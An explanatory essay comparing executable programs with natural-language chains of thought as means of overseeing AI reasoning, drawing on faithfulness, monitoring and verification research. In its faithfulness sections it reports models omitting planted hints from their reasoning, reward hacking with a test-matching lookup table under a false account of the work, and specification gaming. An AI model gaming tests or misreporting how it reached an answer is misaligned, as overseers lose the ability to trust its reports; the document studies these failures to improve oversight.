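# Are Executable Programs Easier to Oversee than Natural-Language Reasoning?

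## Two forms of machine reasoning and the case for programs

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and carry out tasks by generating text. Developers commonly have them generate intermediate steps as well as a result. A model can write those steps in ordinary language, or as a program, database query, logical formula or formal proof that other software then runs or checks. People who depend on these systems need to tell good work from bad, and the two forms require different methods of evaluation.

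The need for oversight has grown with the volume of work that machines produce. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents (language models that use software tools in a loop) a research topic but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers expected to take months to review.

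### What overseeing an AI system involves

Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it did, judging whether the result is right, and correcting it if it is not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when necessary. An overseer can intervene by correcting one output, halting a process, passing a decision to someone senior or retraining the system. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a patient's scan is both monitoring and intervening. Intervening requires enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it.

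The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses the word "oversight" more narrowly. In *Loss of Oversight*, which the institute published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Taylor's online summary defines it as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties.

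The form of a system's reasoning matters mostly because it can make mistakes easier to detect. The authority to act on those mistakes has to come from elsewhere. Overseers need to detect both wrong results and right results reached in an unacceptable way, such as by a lucky guess or by switching off a test before reporting success.

### One problem in both forms

Suppose a clinic has 48 doses of a vaccine. It uses a third of them on Monday and half of the remainder on Tuesday. How many are left? A model that reasons in ordinary language might write:

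> A third of 48 is 16, so the clinic uses 16 doses on Monday and has 32 left. Half of 32 is 16, so it uses 16 more on Tuesday. 32 − 16 = 16. The answer is 16.

A model that reasons in Python, a common programming language, might write:

```python
doses = 48
used_monday = doses // 3
left_after_monday = doses - used_monday
used_tuesday = left_after_monday // 2
doses_left = left_after_monday - used_tuesday
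print(doses_left)
```

The double slash is whole-number division, and the program prints 16.

The first form is a written chain, the step-by-step reasoning that a model produces in ordinary language before or with its answer. The model does both the planning and the arithmetic. No software executes the sentences, so either a person checks them by redoing the arithmetic or a second model scores the text.

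The second version is executable reasoning. The model chooses the steps, and the Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, does the arithmetic. The interpreter also stops with an error if the code is malformed or uses a name that the model never defined. This is a simple mechanical check, meaning a test of an output by fixed rules with no trained model judging it. But the interpreter has no access to the question, so somebody still has to confirm that `doses // 3` is the right reading of "a third of them on Monday", either by comparing the code with the question or by running it on cases with known answers.

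In this example, Monday's use, Tuesday's use and the remainder are each a third of the stock, whatever its size. A program that printed `used_monday` would therefore also give 16, and would give the right number for other stocks that divide evenly. Tests on those stocks would miss the error, and only someone who read the code would notice that it printed the wrong variable.

### From Python to formal proof

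The written chain came first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that large models did much better on complex problems when their prompts included a few worked examples with intermediate steps. The steps became known as a chain of thought, which was later also used as evidence about the model. Taylor rates the written chain as currently the most informative signal for monitoring, and says it helps catch models that exploit flaws in their scoring or change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Taylor adds that it is under significant pressure as the technology changes.

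Early work on programs aimed at accuracy. Language models in 2022 often planned a solution correctly but made arithmetic mistakes. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) wrote prompts with examples that expressed each step as a Python statement and left out the final answer. The model wrote a similar program for a new question, and an interpreter ran it. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 72 percent of the questions this way, against about 66 percent with a written chain of reasoning. The researchers then replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex still solved 61 percent with programs, but less than 25 percent with written chains. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the chains for the small and the large numbers had nearly the same wording, so the model had kept the same plan but got the arithmetic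 wrong.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) arrived at much the same design at about the same time in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They illustrated the problem with a calculation. If a model gets each addition right with probability 0.9, its chance of getting fifty in a row right is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about half of one percent. A program can use a loop of a few lines to have the interpreter do all fifty. They also found that, without examples, a model sometimes put its reasoning into comments, the notes in a program that the interpreter skips. They got the reasoning back into the code by making the model less likely to produce the character that opens a comment.

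Python suits calculations that run in order, but it is less suited to puzzles that require hypotheses, separate cases and elimination. For these, *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) had the model describe the problem instead of the procedure. For the clinic, the description could be three equations: 3*m* = 48, 2*t* = 48 − *m*, and *r* = 48 − *m* − *t*. A solver, software that looks for values meeting every condition at once, returns *r* = 16. Logic-LM used four such engines for different kinds of problem, including the theorem prover Prover9 and Microsoft's solver Z3. When a formula was malformed, the system returned the solver's error message to the model for another attempt. On five sets of logic problems, the method improved on written chains by an average of 18.4 percent.

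Database queries work in a similar way. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that join language models to rule-based software, describes a system called Binder. Binder turns a question into SQL, the standard database query language, and runs the query to get the answer. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) used Datalog, a query language built on logic, for questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. The model supplied densities for the pear and the water, and the query compared them.

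Formal proofs are the strictest kind of executable reasoning. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is code, and a small core program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows by the rules of logic. The clinic's result takes one line:

```lean
example : 48 - 48 / 3 - (48 - 48 / 3) / 2 = 16 := rfl
```

Everything between the first colon and `:=` is the statement. The proof is the word `rfl`, which works because both sides evaluate to the same number. Formally proving serious mathematics takes far more work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took more than a decade and was finished in 2014. AI has greatly shortened this work. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours in 2026 to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force, and another 17 hours to put the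 proof into Lean and check it.

In each of these cases, a model first translates ordinary language into a formal language, a step researchers call autoformalization. Yang and colleagues list the consistency of this translation among the field's main difficulties. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) uses the term "LLM-as-solver" for the other arrangement, in which the language model solves the problem itself.

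Models first used code as a calculator, but by 2026 many agents did their work in it. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys this practice. A harness is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, permissions and a place to run code. Within the harness, an agent writes a script or test, runs it, reads the output or error, revises, and may keep the result for later tasks or share it with other agents. The survey defines code as anything a machine can execute or check, including tests, proof scripts and execution logs.

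Some systems mix the two forms. Chain of Code, which Yang and colleagues describe, runs what it can in an interpreter and has a language model imitate the execution of the rest. *VeryTrace* (2026) compiles a written chain of reasoning into explicit claims, then checks them with both fixed rules and a language model. An overseer of such a system needs to know which parts of the verdict come from rules and which come from another model's judgement.

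### Learned evaluators

An interpreter cannot run ordinary English, so a person or a model has to read it. People can read a few answers closely but not millions, so developers use models for the rest. A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or judges another model's output. One common type, the reward model, gives each answer a numerical score that developers can use in training. A process reward model scores each step of a written chain, so "a third of 48 is 16" should earn a high score and "a third of 48 is 18" a low one. Developers can also instruct a general-purpose language model to read an answer and write a verdict. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this last practice the dominant way of overseeing AI agents. All these evaluators rely on patterns learned in training, and they can fail on material unlike their training data.

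### The argument for programs

The case for executable reasoning draws on several lines of work. Its conclusion is that an overseer who receives a program can tell more reliably what a system did, and whether it was right, than one who receives free text. The argument depends on six premises.

1. The answer comes from the program. In a written chain the model produces both the steps and the answer, and nothing forces the answer to follow from the steps. An interpreter has only the code to work from. Lyu and colleagues describe reasoning of this kind as faithful by construction. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning causes the answer, and they contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Pan and colleagues attach a condition to the guarantee: the model must have formulated the problem correctly.

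2. A machine can check the program, and people can trust the machine. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, looks back on twelve years spent mainly on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for showing that software is correct. He calls their pairing with language models "a marriage made in heaven", because proof checkers with no AI in them can confirm what the model wrote and nobody has to trust the model. Trust then moves to the trusted base, all the software, hardware and assumptions that must be correct for the check to mean what it says. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the certificates that solvers issue with their verdicts. What still required trust afterwards was the kernels, the compilers, a few parsers and the specifications.

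3. What the machine checks is what people wanted. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do or what a proof must establish. For the clinic it might say that the output equals the number of doses left after Tuesday. The premise has to hold under pressure, since developers also use checks to train models, and training of that sort rewards whatever passes. Specification gaming is the name for meeting the letter of a specification, test or score without doing what its author wanted. The design in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* closes one route to it: every accepted verdict needs a machine-checked certificate, so an agent cannot pass by exploiting a bug in a solver. The specification itself remains a matter for human attention.

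4. Free text judged by learned evaluators does worse. Without this premise the argument would show that programs are good for oversight and leave open whether they are better. Zhou and colleagues ask how one probabilistic system can supervise another without inheriting its failures. In their illustration a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. An agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. A language model judging the whole booking might overlook the one-day mismatch. FormalJudge first extracts single facts, such as the total cost and the two dates, using a model only where ordinary software cannot read them off. Z3 then finds that the budget rule holds and the date rule fails. Over three sets of tests the method beat language-model judges by 16.6 percent on average, although the reference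 labels themselves came from a majority vote among three language models.

5. A reader learns at least as much from the program. An overseer needs more than a verdict, particularly when the concern is how the system got there. Chen and colleagues argued that a program with meaningful variable names can be a natural way to convey human thoughts, and Gao and colleagues found such names critical to their method's results. Fu and colleagues add that code exposes intermediate computation in a form that other software can store and act upon. A reader of the clinic's program can print `left_after_monday` and see 32. The premise also makes a claim about monitorability, which is how well a reader of a system's reasoning or actions can tell whether it has a given property, such as cheating on a task. On that count the program has to match the written chain that Taylor rates so highly.

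6. The tasks that matter can take this form. Counting doses can. Deciding which patients should have them first is harder to put into code, and so is writing to a patient who is afraid of the injection. Cost has been a barrier even for software, where the form fits best. Donaldson cites seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of code whose correctness proof ran to about 165,000 lines, and for which re-verification after one added feature took around a person-year. He thinks that projects on this scale might soon become mainstream, since the leading models of late 2025 were so much better at formal proof than their predecessors. Fu and colleagues mark a different boundary. Perception, the physical world, human intent and a model's internal reasoning are not themselves code, they write, though code can record or act on parts of them.

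## Whether the stated reasoning produces the answer

The clinic's program prints 16 because an interpreter ran its six lines. The written chain also ends in 16, but the model could have reached that number without using the sentences before it. The same problem might have been in its training data, or the answer might have appeared elsewhere in its prompt, and the model could then have generated steps that lead to 16. The first premise of the case for programs depends on this difference.

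### What faithfulness means

A chain can be unfaithful even if its steps are sound, because faithfulness depends on what causes the answer. Suppose a model has memorised the answer 16 and writes the clinic's chain to justify it. The chain is correct, plausible (it would convince a reader) and self-consistent (its steps imply the answer), but none of this shows that the model used it to reach 16. Conversely, a model that takes a third of 48 to be 18 and uses that figure in the remaining steps will answer 15. Its answer is wrong but its chain is faithful, and a reader can find the mistake.

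In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled 1,183 reasoning chains from four models, on questions of logic, general knowledge, mathematics and biology. They judged 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers to be unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 chains with wrong answers to be faithful. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the chain produced it. Nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, so the experts relied on visible signs of unfaithfulness, most often a skipped step. They agreed closely, but a rationalisation with no visible gaps would have passed as faithful.

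Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a more exact definition. Call the prompt *P*, the chain *C* and the answer *A*. A faithful chain has to meet three conditions:

- Sufficiency: the chain determines the answer. In symbols, *H*(*A* | *C*), the uncertainty about *A* that remains for someone who knows *C*, is low.
- Completeness: the chain includes everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*), the further information that *P* gives about *A* to someone who already knows *C*, is close to zero.
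- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the chain, so that changing *C* changes *A*.

When an interpreter runs a program, these conditions hold almost by definition. Let *C* be the program and *A* its output. If the program has no random steps and takes in nothing else while it runs, such as a web page or another model's reply, then it fully determines its output, so *H*(*A* | *C*) = 0. The prompt *P* adds no further information about the output, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) = 0 as well. Changing a line changes the output wherever that line affects it. Lyu and colleagues' phrase "faithful by construction" describes these properties. Whether a written chain of reasoning meets each condition has to be tested experimentally.

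### How written chains measure up

In arithmetic problems, a model's written steps are usually sufficient to derive its answer. Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, had GPT-4o-mini write its steps without intermediate numbers or the final answer. A second copy of the model, equipped with calculators and other fixed tools, then tried to recover the answer from the steps without seeing the question. On the GSM8K word problems, it recovered about 98 percent of the answers that the first copy had got right. On HotpotQA, where a question draws on facts from several documents, it recovered about 39 percent. The GSM8K steps therefore almost always contained a complete solution, but the first copy could still have reached its answer some other way.

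A chain is incomplete when it leaves out something in the prompt that changed the answer. Researchers test for this by planting hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which generate a long chain before answering. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to unauthorised access to the answer key.

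A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the wrong option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain acknowledged the hint. Young excluded one of the six hints from this step because it only reordered the options, which left no text for the chain to mention. Of the remaining 10,276 influenced answers, 69.7 percent had chains that acknowledged the hint. The rate ran from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The rate also varied greatly with the type of hint. It was 79.4 percent for hints about the answer key, but only 35.5 percent for hints that the model had picked the same option in an earlier conversation.

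These rates depend heavily on the judge. Young's second method searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It put the overall rate at 82.6 percent. For the professor hint, Sonnet's figure was 53.9 percent and the second method's was 97.3 percent. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Sonnet had to decide whether the chain relied on the hint. The rates also depend on how the hints are worded. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues used less explicit hints in 2025 and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 percent of them, compared with 74.8 percent in Young's test. No single number describes how faithful written chains are, but every model in both studies sometimes left out what had changed its answer.

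Overseers who see only the final reply learn much less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its chains and in none of its replies.

It is harder to measure whether the answer needed the stated steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 classified the sentiment of 100 short texts. The score for how far the answer depended on the steps was 14.1 percent. When told to explain why each step was necessary, the model wrote an average of 17.6 steps instead of 12.3, but the score rose only to 15.4 percent. The model may have had little need for steps because classifying sentiment is easy for a large model.

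The measures can also mislead. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so 54.3 percent of the time. One measure tests whether the reasoning is necessary for the answer by hiding it from the model and recording how far the answer probabilities shift. This measure wrongly ranked the DeepSeek model above Qwen3-8B.

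### Editing the reasoning

The most direct way to test whether the stated reasoning is necessary to the answer is to keep the question, edit the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes as it should. This is difficult with ordinary prose because a chain of reasoning may give the same fact twice or contain steps that do not matter. Shen and colleagues found that inserting mistakes worked best as a test in mathematics, where each step depends on the previous one. On factual questions, the altered step was often peripheral, so researchers could learn little from an unchanged answer.

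Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from a structured intermediate result, so every edit to that result has exactly one right consequence. They had twelve models, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, write the intermediate result and then a final answer.

| Benchmark | Task | Structure the model writes | Edit |
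|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | True-or-false checklist | Flip an item |
| AVeriTeC | Decide whether a claim is true | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | Flip an answer |
| TabFact | Check a statement against a table | Query on the table | Change a column or operator |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a Python function returns | Record of each variable's value, line by line | Change a value |

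One of their CRUXEval examples uses this function:

```python
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

For an input of 3, the model should record that `y` is 4 and answer 8. The researchers change the record so that `y` is 7, put the changed record in the model's partly written reply, and let the model write only the final answer. If the model works from the record, it will answer 14. If it answers 8, it has ignored the record and worked from the function instead.

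Somov and colleagues computed two scores. Let *m*<sub>i</sub> be the structure the model wrote for case *i*, *y*<sub>i</sub> the model's answer, and *C* the fixed rule. An asterisk marks the edited structure and the model's answer after the edit.

*F*<sub>ID</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*C*(*m*<sub>i</sub>) = *y*<sub>i</sub>]

*F*<sub>Strong</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*C*(*m*<sub>i</sub>) = *y*<sub>i</sub> and *C*(*m*<sub>i</sub>\*) = *y*<sub>i</sub>\*]

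The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so each score is a share of the *N* cases. *F*<sub>ID</sub> measures self-consistency, meaning that the answer matches the model's own structure. *F*<sub>Strong</sub> also requires the new answer to match the edited structure. The difference between them is the share of cases that looked faithful before the edit but whose new answer did not match the edited structure.

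On RiceChem, AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, the average difference was around 18 to 23 percentage points. The difference was smaller on TabFact, about 7 points, but agreement could not fall as far there, because the models' answers matched their own queries in only 29 percent of cases on average.

Models tended to follow the structure when they needed it. Grading a chemistry answer means adding up the checklist, and the strongest models lost only 6 to 13 points on that task. On CRUXEval, a capable model can work out the result from the function itself. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own record in 74 percent of cases but passed the stricter test in only 16 percent. As a model gets better at a task, its stated reasoning can therefore become less necessary to the answer.

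Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one of their own errors. This is the opposite of what oversight requires, because a teacher who corrects a checklist needs the grade to reflect the correction.

Ignoring an edit can be defensible, because the model's instructions did not mention tampering and the function in front of it plainly contradicts the altered record. Somov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding instructions to treat the structure as the highest authority. For Qwen3-8B, the stricter score rose from 52 to 63 percent on RiceChem but fell from 31 to 21 percent on AVeriTeC, so confusion about the instructions explains at most part of the result.

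Training on pairs of replies, one that followed the edit and one that ignored it, did more. It raised Qwen3-8B to 73 percent on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, the same training raised accuracy from 63 to 92 percent and made the model more self-consistent, but it did not make the model easier to correct. The stricter score barely changed, at 29 percent.

All twelve were open models, and the researchers switched off the Qwen 3 models' reasoning mode, which writes a long chain of reasoning before the reply. The results therefore describe short structured replies. A model that reasons at length might detect an edit and follow it more reliably, or might recheck the question and overrule the edit.

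### Handing the last step to a tool

In a second experiment, Somov and colleagues had eight models write a checklist, query or record and then pass it to an outside tool, which applied the rule and returned the answer, instead of answering directly. In most combinations of model and task, the difference between the two scores fell below 3 percentage points. The main exceptions were small models on RiceChem, where Gemma-2 2B kept a difference of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B one of 18. These models had trouble writing a correct tool call.

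Much of this improvement follows from the new definition of the answer, which was whatever the model wrote in the first experiment and whatever the tool returned in the second. This changed the condition for self-consistency to *C*(*m*<sub>i</sub>) = exec(arg<sub>i</sub>), where arg<sub>i</sub> is the text that the model passes to the tool and exec(arg<sub>i</sub>) is the tool's output. Because the tool applies *C* exactly, the condition holds whenever the model copies its structure into the call, so the test now measures whether the model copies correctly.

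Copying is still worth testing because a model could have restored its original values in the call after the checklist was edited. The larger models almost never did. A teacher who corrects the checklist in such a system gets the corrected grade. This makes the system as a whole easier to control, but it does not mean that the model has come to rely on the checklist.

The experiment also cannot show why the models failed without the tool. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original difference to the difficulty of applying the rule unaided, and the CRUXEval failures to models bypassing the record. The score would fall under either explanation, because the tool does the calculation and also prevents the model from answering from the question alone.

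### Training models to reason in graphs

Faithful CoT, introduced by Lyu and colleagues in 2023, already used the principle of the second experiment. It requires the model to write code that runs, which the general-purpose models tested in *FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) often failed to do. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored zero with Faithful CoT and 85.2 percent with an ordinary written chain of reasoning. GPT-3.5, which was better at code, scored 75.8 percent with Faithful CoT and 79.8 percent with the written chain. Some questions were also hard to translate into code. *FLARE* gives the example "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?", which calls for judgement and background knowledge that a strict program has no obvious way to express.

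Models have become much better at code since then, and developers can also train them for the format. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, did this with four small models of two to four billion parameters. Instead of prose, the model writes a computational graph, a list of nodes in which each node is either a number or an operation on earlier nodes. The clinic's problem would look roughly like this:

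```json
[
  {"id": "doses",   "type": "const", "value": 48},
  {"id": "three",   "type": "const", "value": 3},
  {"id": "two",     "type": "const", "value": 2},
  {"id": "monday",  "type": "op", "op": "/", "inputs": ["doses", "three"]},
  {"id": "left",    "type": "op", "op": "-", "inputs": ["doses", "monday"]},
  {"id": "tuesday", "type": "op", "op": "/", "inputs": ["left", "two"]},
  {"id": "result",  "type": "op", "op": "-", "inputs": ["left", "tuesday"]}
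]
```

Software evaluates the nodes in order and takes the last value as the answer. The models first learned the format from examples and then went through reinforcement learning. For each problem a model generated 16 graphs, fixed rules scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. On arithmetic problems the score had these parts:

| Part of the score | What earns full marks | Points |
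|---|---|---|
| Form | The output is a valid list of nodes | −2 to 2 |
| Result | The graph evaluates to the correct answer | −2 to 3 |
| Overlap | Node values also occur in a reference graph | 1 for each shared value |
| Stated answer (faithfulness tests only) | The answer that the model writes after the graph is correct | −2 to 3 |
| Agreement (faithfulness tests only) | The written answer equals the graph's result | −2 to 3 |

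A result within 10 percent of the correct answer earned one point, and one within 20 percent earned half a point. Proofs were scored on the choice of facts and the links between them.

The effect on accuracy varied sharply with the task. The table gives averages over the four models. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers reached through free text, and supervised training used worked solutions in prose.

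| Benchmark | Graph training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Supervised written chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ (word problems with altered arithmetic) | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| iGSM (computer-generated word problems) | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Entailment (proofs from science facts) | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| ProofWriter (proofs from facts and rules) | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

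On MATH, graph training achieved less than a third of the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning, so an overseer who required this format for competition mathematics would get work that was easy to check but usually wrong. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that memory partly explains the gap. Their tests indicate that all four models had seen some of the MATH problems before, which would help a model that can reproduce a remembered solution in prose. They also acknowledge that the method suits only reasoning that fits naturally into a graph.

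For the faithfulness tests, the models wrote their own answer after the graph. This let the researchers apply Somov and colleagues' stricter score by editing the graph and checking the new written answer. The score averaged 48.2 percent on iGSM, 40.2 percent on MATH and 52.4 percent on ProofWriter after graph training, compared with 44.0, 21.4 and 49.4 percent after supervised training on graphs. The improvement is modest, given that graph training directly rewarded agreement between graph and answer. On iGSM, Qwen3-4B's answer agreed with its own graph in 90 percent of cases and with the edited graph in 65 percent, but with both in only 48 percent, so even after this training the written answer was an unreliable guide to what the graph computed.

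GSM8k+ provides the clearest case of a model's written answer differing from what its stated reasoning computes. Senatorov and colleagues redefined the arithmetic signs in each of a set of familiar word problems, so that "+" might mean "add and then subtract two", and gave the new definitions in the prompt. Qwen3-4B's graphs evaluated to the correct answer 44.3 percent of the time. The answer it wrote underneath was correct 0.2 percent of the time and matched the answer to the *original* problem 42 percent of the time. The stricter score was zero for all four models.

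The researchers conclude that the models were reciting memorised answers, but the altered problems keep the original graphs, so a model that read its own graph with the ordinary meaning of "+" would also arrive at the original answer. Either way, an overseer would often get the right number by running the graph and almost never by reading the model's statement. The same caution applies to systems that take their answer from a solver. In Logic-LM, Pan and colleagues used either fixed rules or a language model to turn the solver's result into ordinary language. When they used a language model, the final sentence was again free text.

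### Running a program and choosing it

Execution settles how a program led to its output, but not why the model wrote that program. The clinic's answer could have come from a single line:

```python
print(16)
```

This program meets all three of Jia and colleagues' conditions: it determines the output, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing 16 to 17 changes the result. But it contains no reasoning, and if the model got the number from memory or a planted hint, the code doesn't show it.

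Senatorov and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the reference graphs for their training data. They accepted only graphs whose last node was an operation, so that a graph could not simply hold the answer as a plain number while its other nodes did nothing. This rule stops only the simplest version of the problem, since a graph could still reach an answer of 16 by adding 8 and 8. Idle nodes accounted for 36 percent of Qwen3-4B's failures on iGSM. Executable graphs have an advantage here because software can trace which nodes feed the result and flag the rest, whereas no comparable procedure exists for sentences.

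In a program-repair experiment by Jia and colleagues, a model receives faulty code and some of the tests that the corrected version must pass, and is rewarded for passing those tests. They designed the experiment around a failure in which the model returns a lookup table that pairs each test's input with the expected output, while its written reasoning describes a genuine search for the bug. The interpreter runs the table exactly as written, and a reader of the code can see that it is a table, so in this case the program is more informative than the written reasoning. But the overseer still has no reliable account of why the model chose the table, because the only explanation available is the written reasoning, which is false.

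Jia and colleagues tried to improve the written chain by changing reinforcement learning to make the answer depend more on the chain and less directly on the prompt. One version blocks the training signal along the direct connections from the prompt to the answer. In models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, these changes made shortcuts more visible in the chain. Work on written chains remains relevant to systems that produce programs, because a program does not record why the model chose it.

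Another approach is to attach mechanically checked claims to an explanation. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models to explain a piece of code and then make short claims about it, such as how its running time grows with the size of the input. Software supplied the correct claims. The training also pushed the model's internal representation of the explanation to contain the same information. By that measure it succeeded, since a simple classifier could read the correct claims from that representation with a score of 98.6 percent, against 28.6 percent without the extra training.

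In the cases the researchers reviewed, the model's prose explanations gave the right running time about 18 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among three options. Given selection sort, a standard way to put a list in order, the model correctly claimed that running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its prose described a program that "computes the sum of a list with a single pass", with a running time proportional to the length. Raising the weight of the extra training ten-thousandfold made no difference to the explanations, because that training acted on the internal representation and not on the words.

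This result shows that such a mismatch can happen but does not measure how often. The model was the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the researchers deliberately trained it on explanations that did not match the code. They also use "unfaithful" to mean that the prose and the claims describe different programs, which is a weaker sense than one based on causation. Within those limits, the experiment shows that software can confirm the claims without examining the prose beside them. Programs also contain text that goes unchecked. Python skips comments and treats a variable name like `left_after_monday` as an arbitrary label, so both can describe a calculation that the code does not perform.

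## What tests, solvers and proofs establish about a program

An interpreter shows what a program does on one input, but most programs will later run on inputs that nobody has tried. The second premise of the case for programs is that a machine can check those runs too. Software engineers' tools for checking programs range from executing the code once to proving a theorem about every possible run. The stronger tools rule out more errors but take more work.

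### A sorting function and its specification

Suppose the clinic calls its patients from youngest to oldest and asks a model for a program that sorts a list of ages. The model writes this:

```python
def insert(s: list[int], x: int) -> list[int]:
    i = 0
    while i < len(s) and s[i] < x:
        i = i + 1
    return s[:i] + [x] + s[i:]

def sort(items: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    result: list[int] = []
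    for x in items:
        result = insert(result, x)
    return result
```

The function `insert` takes a list that is already in order, steps past every number smaller than `x`, and puts `x` there. The function `sort` starts with an empty list and inserts the ages one at a time. Its full specification has two conditions:

- The result is in order: `result[i] <= result[j]` whenever `i < j`.
- The result is a rearrangement of the input: every age occurs the same number of times in both lists.

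Neither condition is enough alone. A function that always returns an empty list meets the first, and a function that returns its input unchanged meets the second.

Now suppose the model had added two lines just before the `return` in `insert`:

```python
    if i < len(s) and s[i] == x:
        return s
```

These lines skip any age that is already in the list. If two patients are both 52, the list includes 52 only once, and the ages are still in order.

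### Running and testing the code

Both versions turn `[70, 34, 52]` into `[34, 52, 70]`. A run like this takes a fraction of a second and rules out a crash or a wrong answer on that list, but not on any other.

A type checker reads the code without running it and checks that each operation receives the right kind of value. Python ignores annotations such as `list[int]` when it runs, but a separate program such as mypy checks them. Mypy would reject a call that passed patients' names instead of their ages. The programmer has to add a few annotations, and the check takes a few seconds. But both versions of `insert` have the same types, so the checker accepts the faulty one too.

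Example tests pair chosen inputs with expected outputs. They expose the missing patient only if somebody thinks to try two equal ages, and test authors often overlook such cases. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and 85.0 percent of its fixes passed the hidden tests. A language model then looked for inputs on which the passing fixes behaved differently from the developers' own. A new test counted only if the developers' fix passed it and Claude's failed. With these tests added, only 58.2 percent of the 500 fixes still passed, so nearly a third of those that had passed the original tests failed a new one. Some of the differences may be harmless, because a bug report rarely specifies every detail of what the software should do. *VeriBench* notes a similar pattern in the history of popular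 test suites, where each stronger release exposed bugs in code that had passed the previous one.

Property-based testing replaces the examples with a rule. The tester writes the specification as code, and a tool runs it on many random lists:

```python
out = sort(items)
assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))
assert Counter(out) == Counter(items)
```

Whether the tool finds the fault depends on how it chooses its lists. If it draws ten ages between 0 and 100, about 37 percent of the lists contain a repeated age, and a hundred lists will almost certainly expose the fault. If it draws ten numbers from a million possible values, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, and a thousand lists will miss the fault about 96 percent of the time.

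Random testing can refute a claim but cannot establish it. To save effort, the system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) tried random inputs with a tool called Plausible before searching for a proof. It counted a counterexample only after Lean had confirmed it, and it did not treat finding none as evidence that the claim was true.

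### Analysing every run at once

A static analyser also examines code without running it, but it tracks the possible values of variables as well as their types. It covers every run by using approximations, such as a range instead of an exact number. In `insert`, the analyser can record that `i` starts at 0 and never decreases, and that the program reads `s[i]` only right after the check `i < len(s)` succeeds. These facts show that `insert` never reads past the end of a list, whatever the input.

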